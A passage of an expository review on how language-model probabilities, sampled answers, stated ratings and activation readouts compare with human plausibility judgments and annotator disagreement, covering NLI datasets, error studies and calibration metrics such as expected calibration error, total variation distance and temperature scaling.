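# Language models and human judgments of ambiguous plausibility: how well they match, and what calibration to human disagreement shows

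## Plausibility, disagreement and the probabilities read from a model

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Most models in use today also answer questions. Psychologists and computer scientists use both abilities to study how a model separates likely events from unlikely ones, and they compare the results with surveys of people. The comparison is simple when people agree, for instance that a person can stay awake for five hours. It is harder when they disagree, because it isn't obvious what a good answer from a model would be.

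In a 2024 psychology study, Goulding and colleagues asked adults to sort events such as "Someone is about to stay awake for 5 days" into possible and impossible. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 53 percent of the adults called five days possible, compared with 100 percent for five hours and 5 percent for five years. The probability a model should give the five-day statement depends on what that probability is meant to measure. An answer of 0.53 would match the survey. But if sleep research can settle whether five days is possible, a well-informed model should give something near 0 or near 1, and the survey only measures how many people know the answer. As a forecast about a person picked at random, the number should be very close to 0, since hardly anyone is about to stay awake that long.

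Plausibility is how likely or possible people judge a described event to be, as distinct from a forecast. The human response distribution for that statement is the share of the surveyed group that gave each answer, here 53 percent "possible" and 47 percent "impossible".

### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Suppose a town has a lake with swans and a daily newspaper, and someone has kept perfect records of both. The numbers below are invented.

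| | "A swan broke a man's arm." | "A swan ate some grass." |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it happens in the town on a given day | 1 in 100,000 | almost 1 |
| Share of residents who call it plausible | 60 percent | 100 percent |
| Probability that a sentence drawn from the newspaper's archive is this one | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 50 million |

The broken arm happens about once in 270 years, yet most residents find it plausible. The newspaper mentions it 25 times as often as the grass, so a reader who ranked the two events by number of mentions would get the order backwards.

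The rows also have different denominators. The chance of an event depends on the place and period considered. A share of people depends on whom the survey asked and how it worded the question. The probability of a sentence depends on a body of text and on the exact words, so rewording the sentence as "A swan has broken a man's arm" would change the number in the last row but not the chance of the injury. The probabilities of all possible sentences sum to 1, so even a dull and obviously true sentence gets a tiny probability, whereas "plausible" and "implausible" split a total of 1 between just the two of them. A sentence's probability must therefore be converted to the other scale before it can be used to estimate a share such as 60 percent.

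In the position paper *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2025) argue that researchers often treat such quantities as the same. Because of reporting bias, how often something appears in text can differ from how often it happens, since people write about what is unusual and leave out what everyone knows. Language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention the color of a yellow one. The share of people who believe a claim can also differ from the probability that it is true. Wagner and Abend use the shape of the Earth as an example, with figures based on a 2022 survey in which about 10 percent of American adults answered that it is flat. They argue that a model with access to the scientific evidence should not assign a 10 percent probability to a flat Earth just because 10 percent of people believe in it. Whether this also applies to the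 five-day statement depends on why people disagree about it.

### Items with a premise

Many experiments use single statements like the ones above. Others use pairs, in a task that computer scientists call natural language inference: given a premise, judge whether it supports a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, offer this pair:

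- Premise: There was an accident on the highway.
- Hypothesis: Traffic was worse than usual.

Most readers would expect bad traffic, but the accident doesn't guarantee it, since drivers may have heard the news and stayed away. One person may therefore answer "supports" by an everyday standard and another "leaves open" by a strict one, even if they agree on how likely bad traffic is. Kamath and colleagues avoid the three labels and have people rate the likelihood of the hypothesis on a scale from 0 to 100. People judge how plausible the hypothesis is given the premise, and the pair counts as one item, just as a single statement does.

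### Tokens, log-probabilities and activations

In the textbook definition that *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) gives, a language model is a distribution that weights strings of text by their probability of occurring in a language. Models build this distribution out of small steps. They split text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, and at each position they compute a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole string is the product of these steps:

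$$p(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Suppose a model splits "Swans bite." into three tokens, with made-up probabilities of 0.001 for "Swans" at the start of a text, 0.02 for "bite" after "Swans", and 0.3 for the full stop. The probability of the sentence is their product, 0.000006. Longer sentences give numbers too small to handle easily, so researchers add the natural logarithms of the token probabilities, called log-probabilities, instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves. Here the sum is −6.91 − 3.91 − 1.20 = −12.02. A log-probability is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the token.

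Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, a tutorial from Google, illustrates the log probability scale with a model that labels a lukewarm remark about a restaurant. The model gives "Neutral" a log probability of −0.0214, "Positive" −4.8219 and "Negative" −5.6293, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.979, 0.008 and 0.004.

A language model computes next-token probabilities by passing the text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called hidden activations, for every token. After the final layer, the model turns the last of these lists into one score per vocabulary token and rescales the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The activations can carry information about a sentence that these probabilities obscure or leave out.

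### Five ways to get a judgment from a model

The oldest method scores a statement without asking the model a question about it. The tester feeds in the statement and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens, as in the swan example, to get the sentence probability. For a premise and hypothesis, the tester can add up the log-probabilities of the hypothesis tokens only, each conditioned on everything before it. Both versions require the model's probabilities for text the tester chose, so in practice the tester needs a model with public weights or an interface that scores supplied text.

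Other things besides plausibility affect this number. Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, list reporting bias, word frequency, length and the way the model splits words into tokens. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) treats a string's probability as depending on both the message behind it and whether the string expresses that message grammatically, so a grammatical error can lower the score of a sentence about an ordinary event. The usual remedy is to compare a minimal pair, two sentences that differ as little as possible. "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny" contain the same words, so word frequency and length cancel, and the tester checks which sentence gets the higher score. This ranks the two sentences but doesn't produce a figure such as 53 percent for either.

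Putting a question to the model gets around part of this. One of the prompts that Kauf and colleagues use presents a sentence, asks "Is this sentence plausible?" and requests a yes or a no. The tester then looks up the probability of each word as the start of the reply. This is the answer probability, and it at least has the right form for comparison with a yes-or-no survey. Some of the probability usually goes to other openings, so a common step is to rescale:

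$$P(\text{yes})=\frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes})+p(\text{No})}$$

If a model puts 0.56 on "Yes" and 0.24 on "No", dividing the "Yes" probability by the sum of the two gives 0.70. This ignores the 0.20 on replies such as "Possibly" and "It depends". The omission may matter most for statements on which people disagree. Adding the probabilities of all wordings of the same answer helps with "Yes" and "yes", but Wagner and Abend point out that it is unclear where a reply such as "probably heads" belongs. The tester needs log-probabilities only for the reply, and a short list of the most likely tokens is normally enough.

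A deeper difficulty, according to Wagner and Abend, is that a model trained to give good responses has no reason to spread its answer probabilities in proportion to its uncertainty. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, and developers reward a model for predicting the result correctly. The model does best by answering "heads" every time, so the probability of that answer should approach 1 even though the chance of heads is 0.6. Wagner and Abend also note that developers commonly add a penalty that keeps such a model close to the distribution it learned from ordinary text. How much spread remains therefore has to be measured for each model.

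When log-probabilities are unavailable, a tester can ask the same question many times and count the replies, which requires only the model's written output. For a model that answers immediately, the frequency of an answer approaches its probability as the number of samples grows, if the temperature is 1. (Temperature is a setting that sharpens the distribution from which the model draws each token when it is below 1, and flattens it when above 1.) Estimates from small samples are noisy. If the true rate of "yes" is 0.53, thirty samples give an estimate with a standard error of 9 percentage points, and reducing that to below 2 takes more than six hundred.

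A tester can also ask the model directly for a number. Kauf and colleagues have models rate plausibility from 1 to 7, and Kamath and colleagues have them rate likelihood from 0 to 100. This method also needs only written output. Wagner and Abend recommend it for event probabilities because a model that reports "60 percent heads" can be accurate and uncertain at once, though they concede that current models often do it badly. The wording of the request determines which of the three quantities the rating describes. "How likely is this?" asks for the chance of the event, while "What percentage of people would call this plausible?" asks for a share of the population.

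Stated ratings also have both a value and a spread, which are easy to confuse. A model that writes "53" every time gives a middling rating with no variation, whereas adults who split 53 to 47 between "possible" and "impossible" vary about as much as they can. To measure the spread, Kamath and colleagues collect thirty ratings per item from each model.

The last method skips the output and works on the activations. An internal readout starts from pairs of sentences that researchers have already labeled, such as "Someone baked a cake inside a freezer" (impossible) and "Someone baked a cake inside a sigh" (inconceivable, because a sigh isn't the kind of thing that has an inside). Lepori and colleagues take the activations at the final full stop of each sentence, at one chosen layer, subtract one list from the other, and average the differences over many pairs:

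$$\bar v=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(r_i^{+}-r_i^{-}\right)$$

Here $r_i^{+}$ and $r_i^{-}$ are the activations for the two members of pair $i$. The average $\bar v$ is a direction in the space of activations that runs from one category towards the other. Lepori and colleagues score a new sentence along this direction by multiplying its activations by $\bar v$, entry by entry, and summing the products. The score has no natural unit. To predict the share of people who say "possible", they feed the sentence's scores along three such directions into a logistic regression, which turns them into a value between 0 and 1. They fit the regression to the human answers for all items except the one they want to predict.

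This readout requires the model's weights, or at least its activations. It must also be fitted to human data before it can produce any share, so a good match shows that the activations contain the relevant information and that a simple formula can extract it, but not that the model uses that information when it answers a question. The same regression can be applied to sentence probabilities, with the same caution.

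### What the leading models let a tester see

Most of these methods are unavailable on the strongest commercial models. OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that setting; GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do. Even when log-probabilities are available, OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* limits them to tokens the model writes, with at most 20 alternatives per position. These can be enough to find the probability of an answer, but testers cannot use them to score a sentence they supply.

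Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which documents an interface for its Claude models, lists the log-probability setting as ignored and the corresponding response field as always empty. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash returned log-probabilities. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a thread on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked why newer models did not and was told that the 3.X models intentionally no longer return them.

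Repeated sampling fills some of the gap, but providers restrict the sampling settings. Through the interface just mentioned, Anthropic rejects any temperature below 1 for Claude 4.7 and later models and caps higher values at 1, and OpenAI has developers leave out the temperature setting whenever reasoning is on. Reasoning models also write intermediate text that shapes their answer, so the probability of "yes" straight after the question may be a poor guide to how often the model ends up saying yes. Kamath and colleagues give this as a reason for collecting stated ratings, along with the fact that most leading reasoning models don't expose their probabilities.

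Researchers tend to try different methods on different models. Kauf and colleagues compute sentence probabilities on open models with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and Lepori and colleagues take their internal readouts from open models with at most 13 billion. Kamath and colleagues collect ratings from much more capable systems, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3. If an internal readout matches a survey better than a stated rating does, the difference may come from the method, the model, the training or the choice of items. Telling these apart requires testing both methods on the same model and the same items.

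## How people disagree when asked what is plausible

The adults who split 53 to 47 over whether someone can stay awake for five days may almost all have been undecided, with small differences tipping each person's answer. Or about half may have been sure it is possible and the rest sure it isn't. A yes-or-no survey gives the same result in both cases. Telling these cases apart requires many raters per item and a graded scale, such as the 0-to-100 ratings that Kamath and colleagues use.

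### One center or two camps

Even a graded scale can hide the difference if researchers report only summary statistics. Suppose ten people rate each of two statements from 0 (very implausible) to 4 (very plausible), with these invented results:

| | Rated 0 | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 3 | Rated 4 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Statement B | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

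A and B have the same mean rating, 2, and the same variance (the average squared distance from the mean). But most people gave A the middle rating of 2, and nobody gave it to B.

Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, propose an "opposition index" that picks up the difference. They divide the scale into a low, a middle and a high part and compute

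$$\text{index}=2\cdot\min(P_{\text{low}},P_{\text{high}})\cdot(1-P_{\text{mid}})$$

where each $P$ is the share of ratings in that part. If 0 and 1 count as low and 3 and 4 as high, statement A scores 2 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16 and statement B scores 1, the maximum. The usual statistical tests for two peaks need many ratings, and Zhang and Çöltekin designed the index for datasets with only about five per item. It is sensitive to where the boundaries go, however. If only 0 and 4 counted as low and high, B would score 0. They also tried it only on ratings of offensive, hateful and toxic language, so it is unclear how often plausibility ratings would score high.

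### Fifty raters per pair

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, collected enough ratings to check directly whether raters split into camps. They took 100 premise-hypothesis pairs from each of five existing datasets, whose sentences come from sources including image captions, news, fiction and telephone conversations. They asked 50 crowd workers per pair to assume that the premise was true and to show with a slider how likely the hypothesis was to be true. The slider ran from −50 (definitely not true) to 50 (definitely true), but the workers saw no numbers.

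The middle of this slider means that the premise gives no information about the hypothesis, not that the hypothesis has a probability of one half. In one example from the instructions, the premise is that a woman is on a beach and the hypothesis is that she has brown hair. The correct position is the center, whatever share of women have brown hair, because the premise contains no information about her hair. Someone who thinks the odds are even would therefore give the same rating as someone who thinks the question can't be answered.

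Before analyzing the ratings, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski removed 14 workers whose answers correlated unusually poorly with other people's, and 37 who had given too few usable ratings. This left 496 pairs with 39 ratings each on average. They also rescaled each worker's ratings within each batch of 20 pairs to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, because some people push a slider to its ends and others barely move it.

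They then set aside ten ratings for each pair and fitted two models to the rest. One was a single bell curve, which represents a shared center with some spread around it. The other was a mixture of bell curves,

$$p(x)=\sum_{k} w_k\,\mathcal N(x;\mu_k,\sigma_k^2)$$

in which each curve $k$ has its own center $\mu_k$, width $\sigma_k$ and weight $w_k$, the weights add up to 1, and the fitting procedure decides how many curves to use. Finally they checked which model gave the ten unseen ratings a higher probability, averaging over ten random splits. If the extra curves had only captured accidents in the ratings used for fitting, they would not have helped to predict new ones.

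For most pairs, a single curve predicted people's judgments as well as a mixture of curves did. Where the two models differed, the mixture nearly always predicted better. In 20 percent of pairs, a second curve carried more than a fifth of the weight, and a third rarely carried much. In one pair where people split into two clear camps, their judgments depended on whether swatting something has to be forceful. In another, they depended on whether something must have happened if a person "confesses that" it did.

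The 20 percent figure is rough. Ratings often bunch at one end of a slider and trail off towards the middle, and a mixture model may need two curves to describe a single lopsided group, which would make the figure too high. The figure could also be too low, because the models were fitted to 29 ratings on average, and a group of one person in ten would contribute only about three of them and could easily go unnoticed.

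Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that raters disagreed more when they saw more context, which suggests that people don't disagree only because isolated sentences leave so much open. They took sentences from Wikipedia and replaced one word in each with a related one. Some raters compared just the two words, others compared the two sentences, and others saw the whole paragraph around the original sentence. The variance of the rescaled ratings was 0.34 for words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. For example, raters mostly agreed that "boating" neither implies nor rules out "picnicking". When they read a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, one group moved to "contradicts" and a smaller group stayed near the middle.

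Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suggest that people share default readings of bare words, while a longer text gives them more from which to draw different conclusions. They concede that long texts also demand more effort. However, tired raters should produce scattered ratings rather than two clusters. The mixture's log-likelihood advantage over the single curve rose from 0.11 for words to 0.21 for sentences, but was only 0.22 for paragraphs. The increase from words to sentences therefore looks like real disagreement, while fatigue could explain much of the extra variance in the paragraphs.

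### A hundred labels per pair, on selected pairs

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected more answers per item on a coarser scale. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, has 100 new labels for each of 3,113 premise-hypothesis pairs from the large collections SNLI, which is based on image captions, and MNLI, which mixes genres. Crowd workers chose whether the hypothesis was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither, given the premise. In one pair, the premise describes a person gliding under a huge parachute at sunrise, and the hypothesis is that the person is falling to safety. Fifty workers chose "correct" and 50 chose "neither".

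Researchers often check the quality of labels by measuring how well the annotators (the people who assign them) agree, but that makes no sense when disagreement is the object of study. Nie and colleagues instead tested applicants on easy pairs for which more than 95 percent of 50 earlier workers had chosen the same label. About 40 percent failed. They also included similar pairs throughout the work and blocked anyone whose accuracy on them fell below 75 percent. Carelessness therefore probably explains little of a 50–50 split, though a few stray answers on an otherwise clear pair may still be mistakes.

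ChaosNLI can't show how often people disagree about ordinary pairs, because Nie and colleagues relabeled only the SNLI and MNLI pairs on which exactly three of the five original labels agreed, about 15 percent of those available. In a pilot study, they collected 50 labels for each of 100 SNLI pairs on which all five original labels agreed. The average entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer, was 0.31 for these pairs and 0.80 for the SNLI pairs in ChaosNLI.

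Five labels are also a crude filter for disagreement. If 90 percent of people would give one label and 10 percent another, five people picked at random still split three to two about 8 percent of the time, compared with 62.5 percent when people are evenly divided. Clear pairs are common, so a fair number are selected by chance. For example, three of the original five annotators accepted that a woman on a bench wearing headphones was listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new workers chose "neither". The most frequent label changed for 25 percent of the selected SNLI pairs and 32 percent of the MNLI pairs. The filter also excluded pairs on which no label had received three votes, which probably include some of the most divisive.

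ChaosNLI leaves out most of the pairs on which people largely agree, and this affects what later experiments can show. A model that always spread its probability evenly over the three labels would score better on ChaosNLI than on ordinary pairs, while a model that is rightly confident when people agree would gain little from that confidence. Leaving out these pairs also tends to weaken correlations with the amount of disagreement.

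The third part of ChaosNLI covers the complete development set of αNLI, without this selection. It contains 1,532 short stories, and workers choose the more likely of two explanations for each. They nearly all agree on many stories and split almost evenly on many others, with fewer stories in between. Nie and colleagues expect the full SNLI and MNLI collections to show a similar pattern.

### Why people give different answers

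Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, examined 450 of the MNLI pairs in ChaosNLI and assigned likely reasons for the disagreement. Some of it comes from the wording. In one pair, the premise is a speaker's complaint that a venue isn't large enough because about 40,000 people had to squeeze in, and the hypothesis is that the venue doesn't hold many people. Three of the five original annotators said the hypothesis follows and two said the premise contradicts it, depending on what they counted as "many".

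Missing context also leads people to disagree. In one example, the premise is that a park opened in 1935 and, after Indian independence, was named for a man called Corbett. The hypothesis is "The park used to be named after Corbett." Readers have to decide what time the hypothesis refers to and whether "used to" implies that the name has since changed. Of the 100 workers, 36 chose "supports", 34 chose "leaves open" and 30 chose "contradicts".

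The largest category in this analysis is conclusions that are likely but not certain. It makes up 29 percent of the first-round pairs for which an annotator could find a reason. In one example, a character calls something absurd and Sir James nods. Of 100 workers, 63 said this supports the claim that Sir James finds it absurd, and 35 left it open. As with the highway accident, the workers may differ only in their threshold for calling something correct. Researchers can partly correct for such differences when people answer with a slider, but not when they choose among three labels and there is no record of how each worker answers in general.

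The threshold also varies with the phrase added. When a hypothesis repeated the premise and added "said the report", 97 of 100 workers accepted it even though the premise mentioned no report. When another hypothesis added "all year round" to a fact about renting windsurfing equipment, 93 chose "leaves open". Jiang and de Marneffe suggest that people accept an addition when it isn't the main point of the sentence.

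Differences in background knowledge are harder to document, because these surveys don't ask people what they know. Someone who has read about sleep deprivation experiments may well answer the five-day question differently from someone who once stayed up all night and felt terrible. The closest evidence comes from *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (Choi, 2026), which uses 498 MNLI pairs with written explanations from annotators. For about half of the pairs, at least one explanation relied on world knowledge or on what a speaker would normally imply. This shows that annotators used knowledge to answer, but not that they knew different things. Grammar seems to matter much less. Words such as "not", "most" and "only", which change what follows from a sentence, accounted for 3 to 5 percent of the variation in entropy across the 3,113 pairs, although the selection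 of those pairs may have lowered the figure.

People sometimes disagree even when only one answer is right. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes inference items on which annotators disagreed because some had trouble imagining a different scenario. A model that matched the split on such items would be reproducing those annotators' mistakes.

Jiang and de Marneffe argue that identical label shares can mean different things. They suggest that in the Sir James example, the share who answered "supports" can reflect how likely each person thinks it is that he agreed. In the park example, the shares combine several definite readings, and the average need not resemble any one person's view. The distinction is useful, but the share in the Sir James example may not match anyone's estimate either. If everyone thought it 90 percent likely that he agreed, but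 only 63 percent of people considered that likely enough to answer "supports", the share would be 63 percent even though everyone's estimate was 90 percent. Graded ratings of the same pairs would help to settle this, but Jiang and de Marneffe leave collecting them to future work.

### Separating errors from real disagreement

Entry tests screen out careless annotators but don't catch occasional slips by careful ones. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) look for these slips by asking annotators to reconsider their labels. Four annotators with training in computational linguistics labeled 500 of the MNLI pairs in ChaosNLI. They could give a pair more than one label and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, they judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations, including their own, made sense for its label, without seeing who had written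 it. A label counts as an error if nobody who gave it still accepts their own explanation.

One premise states that low costs might bring a newspaper's price for preprints (advertising inserts) to as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece. The hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators answered "leaves open" because a minimum price doesn't determine the maximum, and all four annotators later accepted their explanations. A third answered "supports", but all four, including that annotator, later rejected the explanation. The fourth answered "contradicts" because the text mentions cents and not dollars. Two of the others found this explanation reasonable, but its author no longer did, so "contradicts" also counts as an error.

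The four annotators had given 878 different labels to the 500 pairs, or 1.76 per pair. By this definition 129 of them, 14.7 percent, were errors. Without these, 1.50 labels per pair remained, so most of the disagreement survived. (The paper also gives a figure of 37.6 percent of pairs with self-identified errors. It must rest on a looser count, perhaps of single rejected explanations, because 129 labels can't be spread over 188 pairs.)

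An answer's rarity was a poor guide to whether it was an error. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the 878 labels by how many of the 100 ChaosNLI workers had chosen them. Of the 100 least popular, 35 were errors. For each of the other 65, at least one annotator still stood by the explanation they had written for it. Deleting minority answers from a survey would therefore remove more real disagreement than error, at least on pairs like these.

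The method can miss an error when an annotator misreads a sentence the same way twice, and it can count a defensible view as an error when an annotator gives it up after reading three colleagues' explanations. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, used the same data to estimate how much of the error comes from difficult items, from lasting differences between annotators and from the occasion. When they defined an error as a departure from the consensus label, items varied more than annotators, with standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the model's log-odds scale. When they defined it as rejecting one's own earlier answer, annotators varied far more than items, with standard deviations of 1.19 and 0.05. Chew and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects stable personal viewpoints more than noise around one shared answer. But the data come from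 only four annotators, so one who is unusually willing to reject earlier answers could account for much of the 1.19.

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition on learning from disagreement that uses the first-round labels without applying the second round, so it includes labels that annotators gave and later rejected.

Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025), in *EVADE*, replace the annotators in both rounds with language models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models wrote explanations for all three labels on nearly every pair, which no group of people would do, and then scored how well each explanation supported its label. Discarding low-scoring explanations generally brought the remaining distribution of labels closer to that of the 100 ChaosNLI workers. Zuo and colleagues also report that a newly trained model improved more when errors found by models were removed from its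 training data than when errors found by people were removed. Using models makes the check much cheaper, but the scores then record how models rate an explanation, not whether a person stands by an answer. If researchers clean survey data this way and then use it to test language models, they will be comparing the models with answers that models helped to select.

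## What counts as a match between a model and a group of people

Suppose 100 people judge a premise and a hypothesis, and 60 answer "supports", 30 "leaves open" and 10 "contradicts". Model A gives these answers probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. Model B gives them 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10. Model A gives the highest probability to the answer most people chose, but that probability is far too high. Model B's probabilities are exactly as spread out as the group's answers, but the highest one is on a different answer. Researchers use quite a few measures of how well a model matches a group, and which of these two matches better depends on the measure.

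### Calibration to accuracy

The usual test of a model's probabilities is calibration to accuracy: of the answers a model gives with probability 0.8, about 80 percent should be correct. Expected calibration error measures how far a model falls short of this. The tester takes the model's most probable answer for each item, calls its probability the model's confidence, and sorts the items into bins by confidence. The error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each bin:

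$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of items in bin $m$, $N$ is the total number of items, acc is the share of correct answers in the bin, and conf is the model's average confidence in the bin. If a model is 90 percent confident in its answer to each of the 100 items in a bin and gets 75 right, the gap in that bin is 0.15.

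When people disagree, researchers usually count the most common human answer as correct. In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue that calibration can't be measured properly this way. They consider a model whose probabilities exactly match the share of people who chose each answer on every item. Its top answer is always the most common human answer, so its accuracy is 100 percent. But where people split 60 to 40, its confidence is only 0.6, and the calibration formula counts the gap between confidence and accuracy as an error. The model could reduce that error only by matching the human shares less closely.

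On the SNLI part of ChaosNLI, which has 100 labels per pair, this perfect model has an expected calibration error of 0.25. Since the model is always right, its error is 1 minus its average confidence, so the most common answer received 75 percent of the votes on average. Baan and colleagues also tested RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that they had trained to label such pairs. It chose the majority answer only 74 percent of the time, yet its calibration error was much lower, at 0.14.

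Using the majority answer as the reference causes this problem, and a different reference removes it. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, keep the formula but draw the "correct" answer at random from the answers people gave, then average the result over 100 draws. An answer that 60 percent of people gave counts as correct in about 60 percent of draws, so a model that gives it a probability of 0.6 is well calibrated.

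Even with this repair, expected calibration error is computed over groups of items, so mistakes within a group can cancel. Suppose everyone answers "yes" to half of the items and people split evenly on the other half. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.75 every time is perfectly calibrated, because 75 percent of all answers are "yes", but it is 25 percentage points off on every item. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, object to calibration measures in general because a system that always outputs the overall frequency of each answer is perfectly calibrated, even though its output contains no information about the item.

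Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, keeps the two kinds of failure apart by splitting the average squared difference between model and people into three parts:

$$\text{squared difference}=\text{reliability}-\text{resolution}+\text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability is the squared gap between the model's average probability and the average human share in each bin, so a lower value is better. Uncertainty is the variance of the human shares across items, which does not depend on the model. Resolution is the part of that variance that lies between the model's bins. For the model that always gives 0.75, reliability is 0, uncertainty is 0.0625 and resolution is 0, which leaves a squared difference of 0.0625. A model that separated the unanimous items from the divided ones would have a resolution of 0.0625 and a squared difference of 0.

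### Errors on each item

Baan and colleagues propose comparing the model with people one item at a time. A model is then calibrated to human disagreement if, for each item, its probability for every answer equals the share of people who give that answer. Baan and colleagues measure departures from this in three ways. In the formulas below, $p_k$ is the share of people who give answer $k$ and $q_k$ is the model's probability for it.

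- The entropy error is $H(q)-H(p)$, where $H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$. It is negative when the model spreads its probability less than people spread their answers.
- The ranking score is the share of items on which the model and the people put all the answers in the same order.
- The distribution error is the total variation distance, $\tfrac12\sum_k|q_k-p_k|$.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, describe total variation distance as the share of respondents who would have to change their answers to make the two distributions equal. For the models at the start of this section, the measures come out as follows:

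| | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Supports" | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| "Leaves open" | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| "Contradicts" | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Entropy | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Entropy error | | −0.52 | 0 |
| Same order as people | | yes | no |
| Total variation distance | | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Thirty of the 100 people would have to change their answers to match either model, so both models have a distribution error of 0.30. Model A ranks the answers in the same order as the people do, but its distribution has too little spread. Model B gets the order wrong and disagrees with most people, yet its entropy error is zero because its spread is right. An average distribution error of 0.30 over many items could come from either fault or a mixture of the two.

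The ranking score has its own weakness, because it requires the full order to be right. If 96 people choose one answer, 3 choose another and 1 chooses the last, moving a couple of votes between the last two answers can change whether the model passes. Baan and colleagues also leave open how to handle ties.

### Temperature scaling

Developers often correct an overconfident model after training with temperature scaling. They choose one number, $T$, and apply it to the model's probabilities on every item:

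$$q_k^{(T)}=\frac{q_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j q_j^{1/T}}$$

As with the temperature setting for sampling, a value above 1 flattens the distribution. The order of the answers never changes.

Other researchers had suggested that this correction also brings models closer to human disagreement, and Baan and colleagues tested this with RoBERTa. They deliberately gave the correction an unrealistic advantage by choosing the temperature, 2.0, that gave the lowest expected calibration error on the test items themselves. Expected calibration error fell from 0.14 to 0.03, which is close to perfect by that measure, but the distribution error fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The ranking score stayed at 0.62 because changing the temperature doesn't change the order in which a model ranks the answers.

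A and B show how this can happen. With a temperature of 2, A's probabilities become 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10, and its distance from people drops from 0.30 to 0.09. B's become 0.33, 0.47 and 0.19, but its distance drops only to 0.27, because flattening the probabilities doesn't change their order, and B's order is wrong. A model that matched people exactly would get worse, with its distance rising from 0 to 0.13. Baan and colleagues found the same pattern across items. After scaling, fewer items had very large errors, but fewer had almost no error. RoBERTa's entropy was too low by 0.26 on average before scaling and too high by 0.12 after.

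They chose the temperature to fit the majority answers, so a temperature chosen to fit the human shares might have done better. Tao and colleagues tried both on the SNLI and MNLI parts of ChaosNLI with a larger version of RoBERTa. The calibration error, measured against randomly drawn human answers, was 10.55 percent when they fitted the temperature to majority answers and 3.22 percent when they fitted it to the human shares. Fitting it to a single human label per item worked about as well as using all 100 (2.82 percent).

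Tao and colleagues also explain why fitting the temperature to majority answers makes it too low. If 70 percent of people choose an answer, the majority label gives it a probability of 1, so the fit improves as the model's confidence in that answer approaches 1. Testing only against majority answers would miss this problem. In a simulation with one ambiguous group of items, fitting to majority answers reduced the error against those answers from 3.25 to 1.11 percent but raised the error against individual answers from 6.26 to 9.64 percent.

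Fitting to the human shares still did little to improve the match on individual items. In the ChaosNLI experiment, Tao and colleagues report that squared error fell from 0.537 to 0.520, a small change compared with the drop in calibration error. Kohli similarly found that temperature scaling raised the correlation between a model's entropy and people's entropy only from 0.487 to 0.491 for a model trained on majority answers, and from 0.652 to 0.654 for one trained on human shares. Using one temperature for all items can lower a model's confidence overall, but that temperature contains no information about which items divide people.

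### Other distances between distributions

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k\ln(p_k/q_k)$, is infinite as soon as a model gives zero probability to an answer that anyone chose. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, $m=\tfrac12(p+q)$:

$$\text{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$$

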